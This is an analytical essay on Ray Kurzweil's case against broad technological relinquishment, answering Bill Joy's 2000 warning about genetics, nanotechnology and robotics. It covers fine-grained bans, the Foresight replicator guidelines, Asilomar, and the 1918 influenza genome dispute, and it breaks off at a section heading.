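# Kurzweil's case against broad technological relinquishment

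## Joy's call for relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Technological relinquishment is the choice not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because it seems too dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Joy put the idea at the centre of a public debate in April 2000, when he argued in *Wired* magazine that humanity should forgo certain research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed that these fields could produce catastrophes but disagreed about what to do. He argued that giving up whole fields was impossible, and that the attempt would sacrifice a great deal and leave people less safe. He wanted narrow prohibitions within fields that would otherwise continue, and heavy spending on defences.

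Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the initials GNR. Genetics meant genetic engineering, including the redesign of viruses and bacteria. Nanotechnology mostly meant molecular manufacturing, a proposal to use molecular machines to build products atom by atom, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*. Robotics included artificial intelligence, and Joy worried about a machine as intelligent as a person that could make more of its kind.

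### The meeting at Lake Tahoe

When Joy issued his warning, he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had co-founded, and had earlier written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Markoff (2000), in a news report on the day the magazine went on sale, called him an unlikely prophet who was breaking ranks with a usually optimistic industry. Joy later invested in clean technology at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, according to Lifeboat's *50 Years of Advancements*, a notice for his talk about his career.

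Kurzweil had founded companies in character and speech recognition and made his name by inventing the first reading machine for the blind. He is now best known for predicting that people will merge with their machines. Oreskovic (2026) describes him in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* as a Google researcher and a recipient of the National Medal of Technology and Innovation. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to link brains to computers with nanoparticles inhaled through the nose.

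Joy and Kurzweil began talking in September 1998 in a bar at Lake Tahoe, during a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder. Kurzweil had just debated the philosopher John Searle on whether a machine could be conscious, and he and Searle were still arguing. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that his attention shifted from their argument to Kurzweil's claim that sentient robots were a near-term possibility. Joy respected Kurzweil, but had always thought of such robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

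The passage that troubled Joy most described people handing over one decision after another to machines, until society became too complex for humans to run and they could no longer safely switch the machines off. The reader learned only on the next page that its author was Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began showing friends the passage and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it.

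### Joy's argument

Joy's essay mixes autobiography, the history of the atomic bomb and long quotations, and is not laid out as a proof. Its argument starts from self-replication, the ability to make copies that can themselves make copies. Joy wrote that a bomb goes off once, whereas one robot can become many. Bacteria already replicate, and Drexler's molecular machines would probably have to, because useful work at the molecular scale takes trillions of them.

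Kurzweil (2005), in *The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated how quickly the worst case, known in the field as "gray goo", could happen. He took the living matter on Earth to contain about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a single nanobot, a robot of molecular size, to contain about 10⁶, so turning all of that matter into nanobots would produce about 10³⁹ of them. Reaching that number from one nanobot would take about 130 doublings, since 2¹³⁰ is roughly 10³⁹. At a hundred seconds per doubling, a minimum that he took from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the process would last about three and a half hours. An error of a factor of a thousand in the number of atoms would change the number of doublings by only about ten.

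Kurzweil thought that an outbreak of nanobots from a single point would take weeks to circle the globe because they would travel slowly. He also described a stealthier version, in which the nanobots first spread thinly around the world and then multiply in place. That final phase would take about fifty doublings, or some ninety minutes. These calculations estimate how fast hypothetical machines could cause such a disaster, but they don't establish whether anyone could bring one about.

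Joy noted that building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. He wrote of the GNR technologies that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and feared that individuals would be able to do what only states could do before.

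Kurzweil tells the story of Nate Ciccolo, a fifteen-year-old who in March 2000 used designs from the web to build a papier-mâché model of an atomic bomb for a school project. The model was disturbingly accurate, but harmless because he had no plutonium. Joy's point is that GNR technologies require no similarly scarce ingredient that a government could guard once the design is out. Saying that knowledge alone is enough overstates this, though. By Kurzweil's own account, someone who wanted to alter a virus would still need skill and laboratory equipment, although colleges have both.

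Governments developed the weapons of the twentieth century, mostly in their own laboratories, while companies develop GNR because it sells. Each advance makes sense by itself, but the power and danger accumulate, and nobody makes money by publicising the risks. Nuclear work also separated reasonably well into civil and military parts, and inspectors could detect a test by its radioactivity, but Joy saw no such dividing line in GNR. He feared that habit, desire and economic competition could start an arms race even without an enemy.

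Joy considered two alternatives before he settled on relinquishment. Settling other planets, he thought, would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the problem with them. He thought defensive shields would not be ready in time, and that building them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He therefore proposed "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". To enforce this, he wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected fierce resistance to the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, but he drew hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

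An argument by elimination needs to consider every plausible alternative, and Joy considered only a few. He gave almost no attention to ordinary safety regulation, for instance. His conclusion is also vague about the most important point, which is what to relinquish, because "certain kinds of knowledge" could cover one type of device or an entire science.

### An optimist who shared the fears

Joy quoted Kurzweil, an optimist, as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil had worried about engineered diseases since the mid-1980s. He explained that he left them out of his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, because he did not want to give the wrong people ideas. When critics complained that the book was one-sided, he thought the criticism reasonable and included the dangers in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the manuscript he gave to Joy.

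Debate organisers continued to pair Kurzweil and Joy as optimist and pessimist. Kurzweil remarked on this in a discussion printed in Partisan Review (2002), and said that too many people minimised the dangers. He recalled a meeting at Harvard where a Nobel Prize-winning biologist had said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted that it would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but he held that the rate doubles every ten years, and on that assumption it would take only about thirty. He was applying what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. This thesis made him hopeful about cures, but it also made him take Joy's scenarios seriously, and he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought them far-fetched.

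Gilder, who hosted the 1998 conference, and his co-author Richard Vigilante also opposed relinquishment, but they doubted the dangers and so needed no further argument against it. Kurzweil accepted the dangers, so he had to show that relinquishment would fail or do harm even if Joy was right about everything else. Joy's timing for nanotechnology has not held up. He thought a breakthrough to assemblers, the machines central to molecular manufacturing, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2020. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, was more cautious and put self-replicating nanomachines at least one decade away and probably more than two.

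Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, objected on other grounds. They accepted that self-replicating technologies posed a profound challenge, but thought Joy had the tunnel vision common to most technological prophecy. In their view, he focused on the technology and overlooked the society around it, which made him overestimate the threats and underestimate the solutions. The criticism also bears on Kurzweil, since he too wrote of these technologies as inevitable.

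### The reply in three texts

Kurzweil made his case over five years, reusing whole paragraphs from one version to the next. *Promise and Peril*, published in the trade magazine *Interactive Week* on 23 October 2000, already contained much of it. In that article he cited cancer patients waiting for treatments, warned that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide, and predicted that abandoned fields would continue underground. Kurzweil thought he and Joy disagreed over "granularity", his word for how large or small the thing given up should be. He accepted relinquishment of specified dangerous designs, such as machines able to replicate in a natural environment, but rejected it for a field as large as nanotechnology.

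Kurzweil presented the next version of his argument on 9 April 2003, at a House Science Committee hearing on a nanotechnology research bill, which by his account Joy's article had partly inspired. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) said that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, a trend he thought unstoppable, and that most technology would therefore be nanotechnology by the 2020s. (In 2005 he gave the factor as about four.) He now added that stopping the field would take a totalitarian government. He also told the committee that broad relinquishment was the surest way to prevent anyone from developing defences, a claim absent from *Promise and Peril*. He said that the most immediate danger came from engineered viruses and that antiviral drugs deserved much higher priority.

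Kurzweil gave his fullest reply in the 2005 chapter. He expanded his call for defences into a programme, with spending of tens of billions of dollars a year, and accepted that short, well-defined moratoriums might sometimes be necessary. He also conceded that none of his safeguards would hold against strong AI, his term for AI at or above human level.

In 2000 and 2003, Kurzweil presented relinquishment as Joy's most controversial recommendation, but in 2005 he attributed it to "relinquishment advocates such as Bill McKibben", an environmentalist who held that humanity already had enough technology. Kurzweil reported that Joy had told him in a private e-mail that he had been misread and had never intended broad relinquishment. Joy wanted limits on technologies that are too dangerous, such as a prohibition on self-replicating nanotechnology, which Kurzweil found reasonable with two exceptions.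 By then, Joy was investing in nanotechnology for renewable energy.

The original essay partly supports Joy. He wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", and he thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing. But he also asked for limits on knowledge as well as on devices, and for inspections on an unprecedented scale, which seems more than a ban on a few designs would require. McKibben is a clearer example of the position Kurzweil attacked.

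Across the three texts Kurzweil makes four claims against broad relinquishment:

1. Nobody can give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because it consists of many small advances spread through all of technology, and only a totalitarian world government could stop them.
2. Giving it up would sacrifice cures for disease, relief from poverty and economic growth.
3. A ban would drive the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible people.
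4. A ban would keep responsible researchers from the knowledge and tools they need to build defences.

Kurzweil's objections make different assumptions about how well a ban would work. A ban would deprive patients of cures only to the extent that it stopped research, but he also warns that research would go underground, which assumes that the ban would partly fail. Both could happen, since a law might well stop hospitals and companies but not terrorists. Much of his case therefore depends on who would obey the ban.

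## The levels of relinquishment

How many people would obey a ban depends partly on what the ban covers. Kurzweil sorted the possibilities into three levels.

Total relinquishment means giving up all modern technology, including technology already in everyday use. Kurzweil's example is Kaczynski, who "would have us renounce all of it". Kurzweil called this neither desirable nor feasible, although he agreed with Kaczynski that the good and bad parts of technology are hard to separate. Broad relinquishment means giving up a whole field while keeping the rest of technology. His example is nanotechnology. People would keep their cars and antibiotics, but laboratories would stop all work at the molecular scale, whether for solar cells or for weapons. Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up specified designs or practices within a field that otherwise continues. Kurzweil's example is a machine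 that can copy itself in the natural environment.

A broad ban stops every project in a field, whereas a fine-grained ban stops only projects with particular features. Kurzweil drew this contrast for genetically modified crops in his 2005 chapter. He wanted each product tested for safety and did not claim that all such crops are safe, but he objected to campaigners who treated every modified organism as inherently hazardous.

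In his own texts, Kurzweil presents defensive development as a complement to restraint. Summaries of his view often list it last in a different set of three, after broad and fine-grained relinquishment, which makes it look like the mildest degree of restraint. After recommending fine-grained relinquishment in *Promise and Peril*, he added "other protections", such as regulatory oversight, technological "immune" responses and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He also paired the two in a magazine article excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, where he warned that broad relinquishment would distract people from building defences. A government could therefore follow his advice by banning a dangerous design and also paying for defences against it.

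### A rule against replicators in nature

Kurzweil took his model of the narrow level from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Its guidelines came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and their central rule is: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Developers could still build a replicator that works only in a factory, for instance by making it depend on a fuel not found in nature or on instructions broadcast from outside. Kurzweil wanted exceptions for self-replicating probes to explore other planetary systems and for a planetary immune system of nanobots, which would live in the natural environment and destroy rogue replicators. Robert Freitas thought that surveillance and factories making non-replicating defenders would be enough. Kurzweil agreed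 for the early stages, but he expected that the defenders would eventually have to replicate on the spot to keep up with the rogue replicators.

The exception for an immune system is large, because it would release into nature the kind of machine that the rule excludes. Kurzweil knew this, and in an imaginary conversation in the 2005 chapter he has Charles Darwin point out that a hacker could switch on the defending machines' ability to replicate without end. Kurzweil's character answers only that people will have to be careful.

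A fine-grained rule also needs an exact definition of what it forbids. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defined an autonomous replicator as a device that contains all the machinery needed to build a device like itself, along with the design instructions and the means of interpreting them. A machine that receives its instructions by broadcast does not contain them, so it falls outside the definition. Kurzweil favoured this arrangement, which the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture, and suggested a separate ban on replicators that carry their own instructions.

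The rule later became stricter. In 2004, Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing could work like an ordinary factory, with small tools making parts for larger ones and no need for self-replicating assemblers. The Foresight Institute then revised its guidelines so that manufacturing systems would contain no self-replicating machines, and developers would avoid such machines elsewhere except in approved and controlled circumstances. Giving up replicators now seemed a small sacrifice, because manufacturing might not need them and nobody had built one. The guideline therefore offers little evidence about whether companies would give up a dangerous design that was already making them money.

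### What granularity measures

A proposal can be sweeping in one respect and modest in another, so a single scale of "granularity" from coarse to fine doesn't fully describe it. It can cover a whole field or one design, and it can restrict products or knowledge. The Foresight rule restricts devices and leaves scientists free to study replication. Joy wanted to limit knowledge too, which could mean never doing an experiment, or doing it and keeping the result from most people.

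Restrictions also differ in how long they last. Kurzweil accepted short moratoriums in principle but doubted that nanotechnology would need one. His three levels do not cover a temporary halt to a whole field. This gap matters in the later dispute over whether an AI pause counts as broad relinquishment.

Finally, a restriction may be voluntary or compulsory. The 2004 Foresight guidelines were scorecards on which developers rated themselves from 0 to 5. The institute hoped that later versions could become law, with random inspections and stiff penalties. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expected governments everywhere to regulate replicators very tightly. Kurzweil's warning about totalitarian government applies to compulsory bans, but not to a group of scientists who choose to stop.

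Narrow bans sacrifice less than broad ones, but Joy noticed a problem with them that Kurzweil passed over. He wrote that verification gets harder as it becomes harder to tell relinquished activities from legitimate ones. An inspector enforcing a ban on all nanotechnology would only have to establish that a laboratory was doing nanotechnology, while one enforcing the Foresight rule would have to work out whether a particular machine could copy itself outdoors.

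The table compares several cases on these dimensions.

| Case | Thing given up | Product or knowledge | Duration | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight guideline | Machines able to replicate in nature | Product | No end date | Voluntary at first |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Knowledge, through experiments | Until scientists agreed on rules | Voluntary |
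| Asilomar rules | The riskiest experiments, with others allowed under containment | Knowledge, through experiments | Open to revision | Compulsory for federally funded research |
| Animal-organ moratorium | Transplants of whole animal organs into people | Medical procedure | Temporary | The surgeons' own organisation |
| 1918 influenza proposal | Open publication of the full genome | Circulation of knowledge | No end date | Agreements among scientific organisations |

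### Gene-splicing and animal organs

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria might acquire genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The pause lasted until February 1975, when researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on rules. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments and allowed others under two kinds of containment. Physical containment meant secure laboratories, and biological containment meant using organisms too weak to survive outside them. (Kurzweil gives slightly different dates, placing the start of gene-splicing in 1975 and putting the length of the moratorium at ten months.)

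Kurzweil describes the moratorium as covering "the technology", which would make it broad but temporary. But the scientists asked to pause only certain types of experiment, so the rest of molecular biology could continue. Their request still restricted knowledge, because nobody could learn the results of experiments that weren't performed. Fine-grained relinquishment can therefore include limits on knowledge, the part of Joy's proposal that sounded most alarming.

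Kurzweil wrote that biologists had followed the rules strictly and reported no accidents in thirty years. The Foresight Institute also saw the rules as a precedent. The National Institutes of Health had turned them into guidelines, and privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review even though they did not have to. The agency later gradually relaxed the guidelines. The good safety record may mean the precautions worked, or that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. The relaxation suggests the second explanation is at least partly right.

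Kurzweil was much less pleased with another moratorium, on transplanting whole animal organs into people. The organisation representing the world's transplant surgeons had imposed it for fear that dormant viruses resembling HIV would pass from pigs or baboons into the human population. Kurzweil complained that this could delay help for the millions of people who die each year of heart, kidney and liver disease. He pointed instead to a proposal by Martine Rothblatt, the chief executive of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. Under her plan, an international authority would inspect herds of genetically engineered pigs and approve those free of pathogens, and countries that enforced the rules would receive a fair share of the organs. Kurzweil disclosed that he sat on United Therapeutics' board.

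This moratorium was fine-grained for transplant medicine, since surgeons gave up one procedure and continued with the rest, but it blocked the main purpose of the work for people who bred pigs to supply organs. Whether a restriction counts as broad or narrow therefore depends on how one defines the field, and Kurzweil gave no rule for defining it. His objection also shows that even a narrow, temporary restriction can fail his test if he expects it to cause too many deaths.

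Surgeons have since begun transplanting such organs. In January 2022 a team in Baltimore gave a man the heart of a genetically modified pig, bred by a subsidiary of United Therapeutics, and later found a pig virus in the transplanted heart. The original worry was therefore reasonable, but it did not justify waiting forever.

### Ordinary safety regulation

Kurzweil called safety regulation "essentially fine-grained relinquishment", which stretches the term. A drug regulator mostly sets conditions, letting a company sell a drug if the company has tested it and the results are good enough. Society gives something up only when the regulator refuses a product, or when the cost of testing discourages a company from developing one.

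If every safety condition counts as relinquishment, then so do building codes, and almost nobody opposes fine-grained relinquishment. Kurzweil would then concede very little to Joy by accepting it. He concedes more if the term covers only outright prohibitions, such as the one on replicators that can survive in nature. It seems better to keep the term for prohibitions and to treat conditional approval as a related policy. Kurzweil wanted medical regulators to move faster, so he was not asking for more safety conditions in every field.

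### The genome of the 1918 influenza virus

Five years after *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil joined Joy in asking for a restriction on knowledge. Researchers had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Kurzweil objected first. He wanted immediate steps to remove the data, as KurzweilAI reported in *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). Eight days later, the *New York Times* printed Kurzweil and Joy's *A recipe for destruction* (2005), which called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" and compared it to publishing precise designs for an atomic bomb.

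They thought the genome was more dangerous than a bomb design, partly because, as Joy had argued before, nobody would need rare materials to use it. They also cited estimates that an atomic bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, while a deadly and highly contagious virus might kill tens of millions or more.

Supporters of publication answered that the genome would help scientists worldwide detect and defend against future pandemics. The journal *Science* had made the GenBank deposit a condition of publishing the research. Kurzweil and Joy replied that scientists could publish specific insights, such as a mutation that might help explain the virus's virulence, without releasing the full genome. Scientists could perhaps share the genome itself with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. Kurzweil and Joy called for international agreements among scientific organisations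 to limit such publications, and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological viruses. They admitted that a genome was hard to withdraw once published.

Kurzweil's proposal with Joy is fine-grained in subject, since it concerns only the sequences of dangerous viruses. It is a borderline case of relinquishment, because scientists would keep the knowledge and only stop sharing it with everyone. It is also in tension with what Kurzweil had written about computer viruses. He credited the success against them to the wide availability of the necessary knowledge, and argued that restricting it would have made things worse. He could reply that he had meant availability to responsible practitioners, who would still get the influenza genome under the proposal, but knowledge of computer viruses had spread to practically anyone who wanted it, so the comparison gives little support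 to controlled access. By 2005 Kurzweil seems to have accepted that for some biological information the danger of openness outweighs the benefit, which had been Joy's point about "certain kinds of knowledge".

### McKibben's "Enough"

Bill McKibben, whom Kurzweil's 2005 book names in Joy's place, worried less about terrorists and runaway machines than about what new technologies would do to human life if they worked. His book *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003) argues mainly against germline engineering, which changes genes that a child will pass on to later generations. McKibben feared that parents would have to compete in buying improvements for their children, and that each year's improvements would soon be out of date. He also feared that a person whose parents had paid for her talents might never know whether her achievements were her own.

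McKibben distinguished germline engineering from gene therapy for people who are already ill, which he saw as an extension of ordinary medicine. He worried that advanced robotics and nanotechnology, like germline engineering, could leave people with nothing meaningful to do. He argued that people in rich countries should be able to look at what they have and decide that it is enough, even though many smaller improvements are still worth making.

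Kurzweil (2004) put this more starkly in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, writing that McKibben thought further progress should end. He quoted McKibben's comparison of technology with beer, in which one or two are good but a person who drinks eight will probably regret it. Kurzweil replied that the comparison leaves out the suffering that technology could still relieve. That is a good answer to someone who wants all progress to stop, but it is a much weaker argument against a ban on germline engineering, which would leave nearly all cancer research untouched. The two men do disagree directly about nanotechnology, since Kurzweil expected nanobots in the bloodstream to destroy pathogens and repair DNA.

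The position Kurzweil ascribes to McKibben, keeping existing technology but ending further progress, also fits poorly into the three levels. It gives up less than Kaczynski's position and more than abandoning only nanotechnology. Kurzweil called it broad relinquishment, then introduced the abandonment of certain fields as "another level".

### Whether Joy proposed broad relinquishment

In 2000 Kurzweil defined the relinquishment that Joy recommended as "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research". Joy himself said people should "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". He did not propose abandoning nanotechnology or any other named field. In discussing genetic engineering, he said his main concern was "narrower" than the general debate about modified crops, and that he most feared the power to create an engineered plague. His greatest fear about nanotechnology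 was an accident with replicating assemblers.

Joy wanted to build on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, which left biologists and chemists free to continue their other work. This also suggests that he did not want whole fields to disappear. His remark about telling relinquished activities from legitimate ones would make little sense if they did, because no legitimate activities would remain in those fields.

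Joy's conduct after the essay is more mixed. In May 2000, weeks after it appeared, he took part in a Foresight Institute session on the draft guidelines. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful, and the institute adopted the idea. Someone who wanted nobody to develop molecular manufacturing would have had less reason to help write rules for its developers, though such a person might have seen the rules as second-best. The same month, he told an audience near Washington, "I won't work on nanotechnology", according to Route Fifty's *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (2000). He ruled out the whole field for himself, but in the same talk he suggested only that society should limit some research.

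Other readers also thought Joy wanted something sweeping. A contributor to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) understood him to mean that people must refrain from "developing all such technology". Joy's admirers and critics were already arguing about this in 2000, when a *Wired* reporter covering one of his talks wrote, in a piece excerpted by the Foresight Institute, that some people had misinterpreted him as calling for a ban. In *How much do we need to know?*, Huang (2006) summarised Joy's message as limiting access to information and technologies that would give malign individuals unprecedented power.

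Kurzweil's paraphrase was therefore broader than what Joy wrote, but Joy's reasoning supports a broader ban than the one he asked for. He warned that the final step to uncontrolled replication might not be large or hard, and that the breakthrough could come suddenly. If so, a ban on the finished replicator might come too late, because researchers could lawfully do everything except the last small step. Someone who believed this would want to stop the work earlier, which would mean banning more ordinary research. Joy never said at what stage he would stop the work, so Kurzweil had to supply his own answer.

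In February 2004, Kurzweil still attributed the idea of abandoning whole fields of technology to Joy's essay. In his 2005 book, he described this level of relinquishment without naming a supporter. The book's clearest opponents of a whole field are the campaigners against genetically modified crops. Joy was not one of them, since he approved of golden rice.

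## The claim that broad relinquishment is impossible

Kurzweil meant different things in different places when he claimed that people cannot give up a field such as nanotechnology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called giving up whole fields "untenable" and nanotechnology "inevitable". Two years earlier, he had told Congress that stopping such technologies "is not feasible".

The claim that a ban is impossible can mean several things, and different evidence would count against each version. It may mean that no group of people, however determined, has the power to carry out a ban. It may mean only that people won't do it, because too many of them want what the technology offers. It may mean that a ban could work, but only with unacceptable consequences, such as the loss of political freedom. Or it may mean that a ban could last for years or decades but not forever.

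| Meaning of "impossible" | A statement by Kurzweil that needs it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the power to do it | Nanotechnology is not a single field that people can "simply relinquish" | A comparable field that people did stop |
| People won't do it | Expecting armed forces to give up nanotechnology is "highly unrealistic" | Rivals who agreed to stop and did |
| It would cost too much | It would take a totalitarian state, which conflicts with society's values | A ban that governments enforced by ordinary inspection |
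| It cannot last for ever | Nanotechnology is the "inevitable end result" of miniaturisation | A feasible capability that people never develop, although science continues |

Kurzweil's strongest statement was that the "only conceivable way" to stop progress in genetics, nanotechnology and AI would be a worldwide totalitarian system. This implies that stopping is within human power. He objected to such a system and predicted that nobody would establish one, so his case depends mostly on that prediction and on his judgement that stopping progress would not justify totalitarianism. Joy could accept that no ban would last forever and still want one that lasted fifty years.

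### Trends and small steps

Kurzweil's argument starts from the law of accelerating returns. In one feedback loop, each generation of technology helps to build the next. Kurzweil described a second loop to Congress, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, and the investment speeds up progress again. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but he argued that by then people are already looking for a replacement. He had compared 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the computing speed $1,000 could buy had risen exponentially through four kinds of hardware before the integrated circuit.

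Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If so, people make progress at twice the present rate in the first decade of a century, four times in the second, and so on. The century adds up to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000 years of progress at the present rate, the figure he gave Congress.

The trend that matters for nanotechnology is the shrinking size of parts. In 2003 Kurzweil gave the rate as a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, which halves a part's length every four years and reduces its volume by a factor of about 175 in ten years. At that rate, a part ten micrometres long, roughly the size of a blood cell, would reach 100 nanometres, a common upper limit for nanotechnology, in about 27 years. With the factor of about four that he gave in 2005, it would take 33 years.

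The higher figure closely matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size doubles about every two years. Five doublings in a decade give 32 times as many transistors, so each transistor's length and width must shrink by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. Kurzweil also applied his figure to mechanical devices.

A curve like this reflects what people chose to fund and buy. Kurzweil's own theory implies this, since one of its feedback loops is investment. He told Congress that American venture capitalists had put about $10 million into high technology in 1974 and a hundred times as much in 2003, even during a recession. A government ban on a field removes much of this money, so a trend from years without a ban cannot show that a ban would fail.

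The research bill before the committee was itself such a choice. Another witness at the hearing, Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wondered whether much of the money would be "badly wasted in a time of great need", as Semiconductor Digest reported. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he also feared that strong social forces drive the people who promote new technologies, while people with concerns "tend to speak later and more hesitantly". If he was right, a technology may look inevitable partly because its supporters organise before its critics do. This suggests that the speed of the field depended on who sought funding and who heard their requests, though it doesn't show that Congress could have stopped nanotechnology.

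Kurzweil could agree that people make these choices but reply that the choices are too numerous and too well motivated to change. He pointed out that his curves had continued through recessions, and said that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop them. But a ban changes companies' reasons to invent things, whereas a recession only leaves them with less money. Similarly, a toll can change how many drivers use a busy road, even if its traffic is predictable.

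The argument from miniaturisation also depends on what counts as nanotechnology. Kurzweil told the committee that the word now covered almost anything with key features under about 100 nanometres, and that electronics had already passed that threshold. The trend towards smaller chips makes this kind of nanotechnology very hard to avoid. But Joy feared self-replicating assemblers, and making a device smaller does not make it copy itself. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors for years after the hearing, yet nobody had built such an assembler by 2020.

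Kurzweil also argued that there is no obvious place to stop. Nanotechnology would arrive through "hundreds of small steps forward, each benign in itself", and a government can hardly ban harmless research. However, a long chain of harmless steps can still include one that is hard to carry out and easy to monitor. Nuclear physics also advanced through many harmless discoveries, but anyone who wants a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

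In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he couldn't have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had then closed every university physics department, the students it shut out would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists in other countries would have found it independently. A ban on glass would have worked no better, since broken pieces lie everywhere.

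Kurzweil's pessimism about bans is entirely justified in the imaginary case, where the last stage of making a nuclear weapon requires nothing scarce. In reality that stage does require something scarce, and seventy-three years after Hiroshima, nine states had nuclear weapons and Bostrom knew of no evidence that any other group had ever had them. Both cases involve the same kind of gradual scientific progress, so one has to look at the particular technology to know whether a ban could work.

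Joy considered GNR technologies so dangerous because they need no rare materials or large facilities, but this would also make the relinquishment he proposed hard to enforce. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, agreed that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to make a ban on such technologies completely watertight.

Some biological work still depends on a few suppliers or laboratories. Researchers order synthetic DNA or make it with specialised machines. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies could make it for everyone, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Some dangerous techniques may also be so difficult at first that only experts in certain laboratories can use them for several years. During that time, screening the people who work there could reduce the risk. These measures become less effective as equipment gets cheaper, which is a reason to introduce them early.

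### Separating a field from the rest of technology

Even if a government could identify the step it wanted to block, blocking it might damage much else. Kurzweil made this point by quoting Ted Kaczynski, whom he at first called only "one observer". Kaczynski described modern technology as "a unified system" whose parts all rely on each other, so that nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good ones. His example was medicine, which depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on expensive equipment that only a rich and technologically advanced society can produce. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's view that technology does more harm than good but agreed that its benefits and risks are "deeply entangled".

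Kaczynski concluded from this that people had to give up the whole system to be rid of its harms, while Kurzweil concluded that they had to keep whole fields to enjoy the benefits. If the passage were literally true, it would also rule out the narrow bans that Kurzweil supported. A ban on replicators that can survive in nature, for example, is meant to remove a bad part of nanotechnology and keep the rest. Kurzweil must therefore think that people can separate some parts of technology from others.

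The passage also leaves out the direction of dependence. Medicine depends on chemistry, but chemists could continue their work if surgeons gave up a particular operation. A ban does the most damage when many other activities rely on the banned technology, as they do on computer chips, and much less when few do. The example of medicine shows that one valuable field needs many others, but not that every field is equally necessary to the rest.

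Kurzweil could answer that separation becomes harder as a ban gets broader. Nanotechnology, as he used the term, was "far from a single centralized effort" and included many projects with different goals, from electronics to medicine. He told Congress that people could not give it up without giving up essentially all of technology. If the ban covered everything under 100 nanometres, that claim would be exaggerated but contain a good deal of truth, because the ban would include modern computers and much of what depends on them. A ban on molecular manufacturing alone would have left the chip industry in place. His claim is therefore most convincing under the broader definition, which also covers more harmless products.

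A better argument for entanglement is that researchers learn from each other's work. Better microscopes for inspecting chips, for example, might also help researchers position single atoms. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, and suggested that a more realistic urn would have elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. A government could forbid molecular manufacturing and find twenty years later that permitted research had made it much easier. The ban would still have worked for those twenty years, but it would have become harder to enforce.

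### Competition

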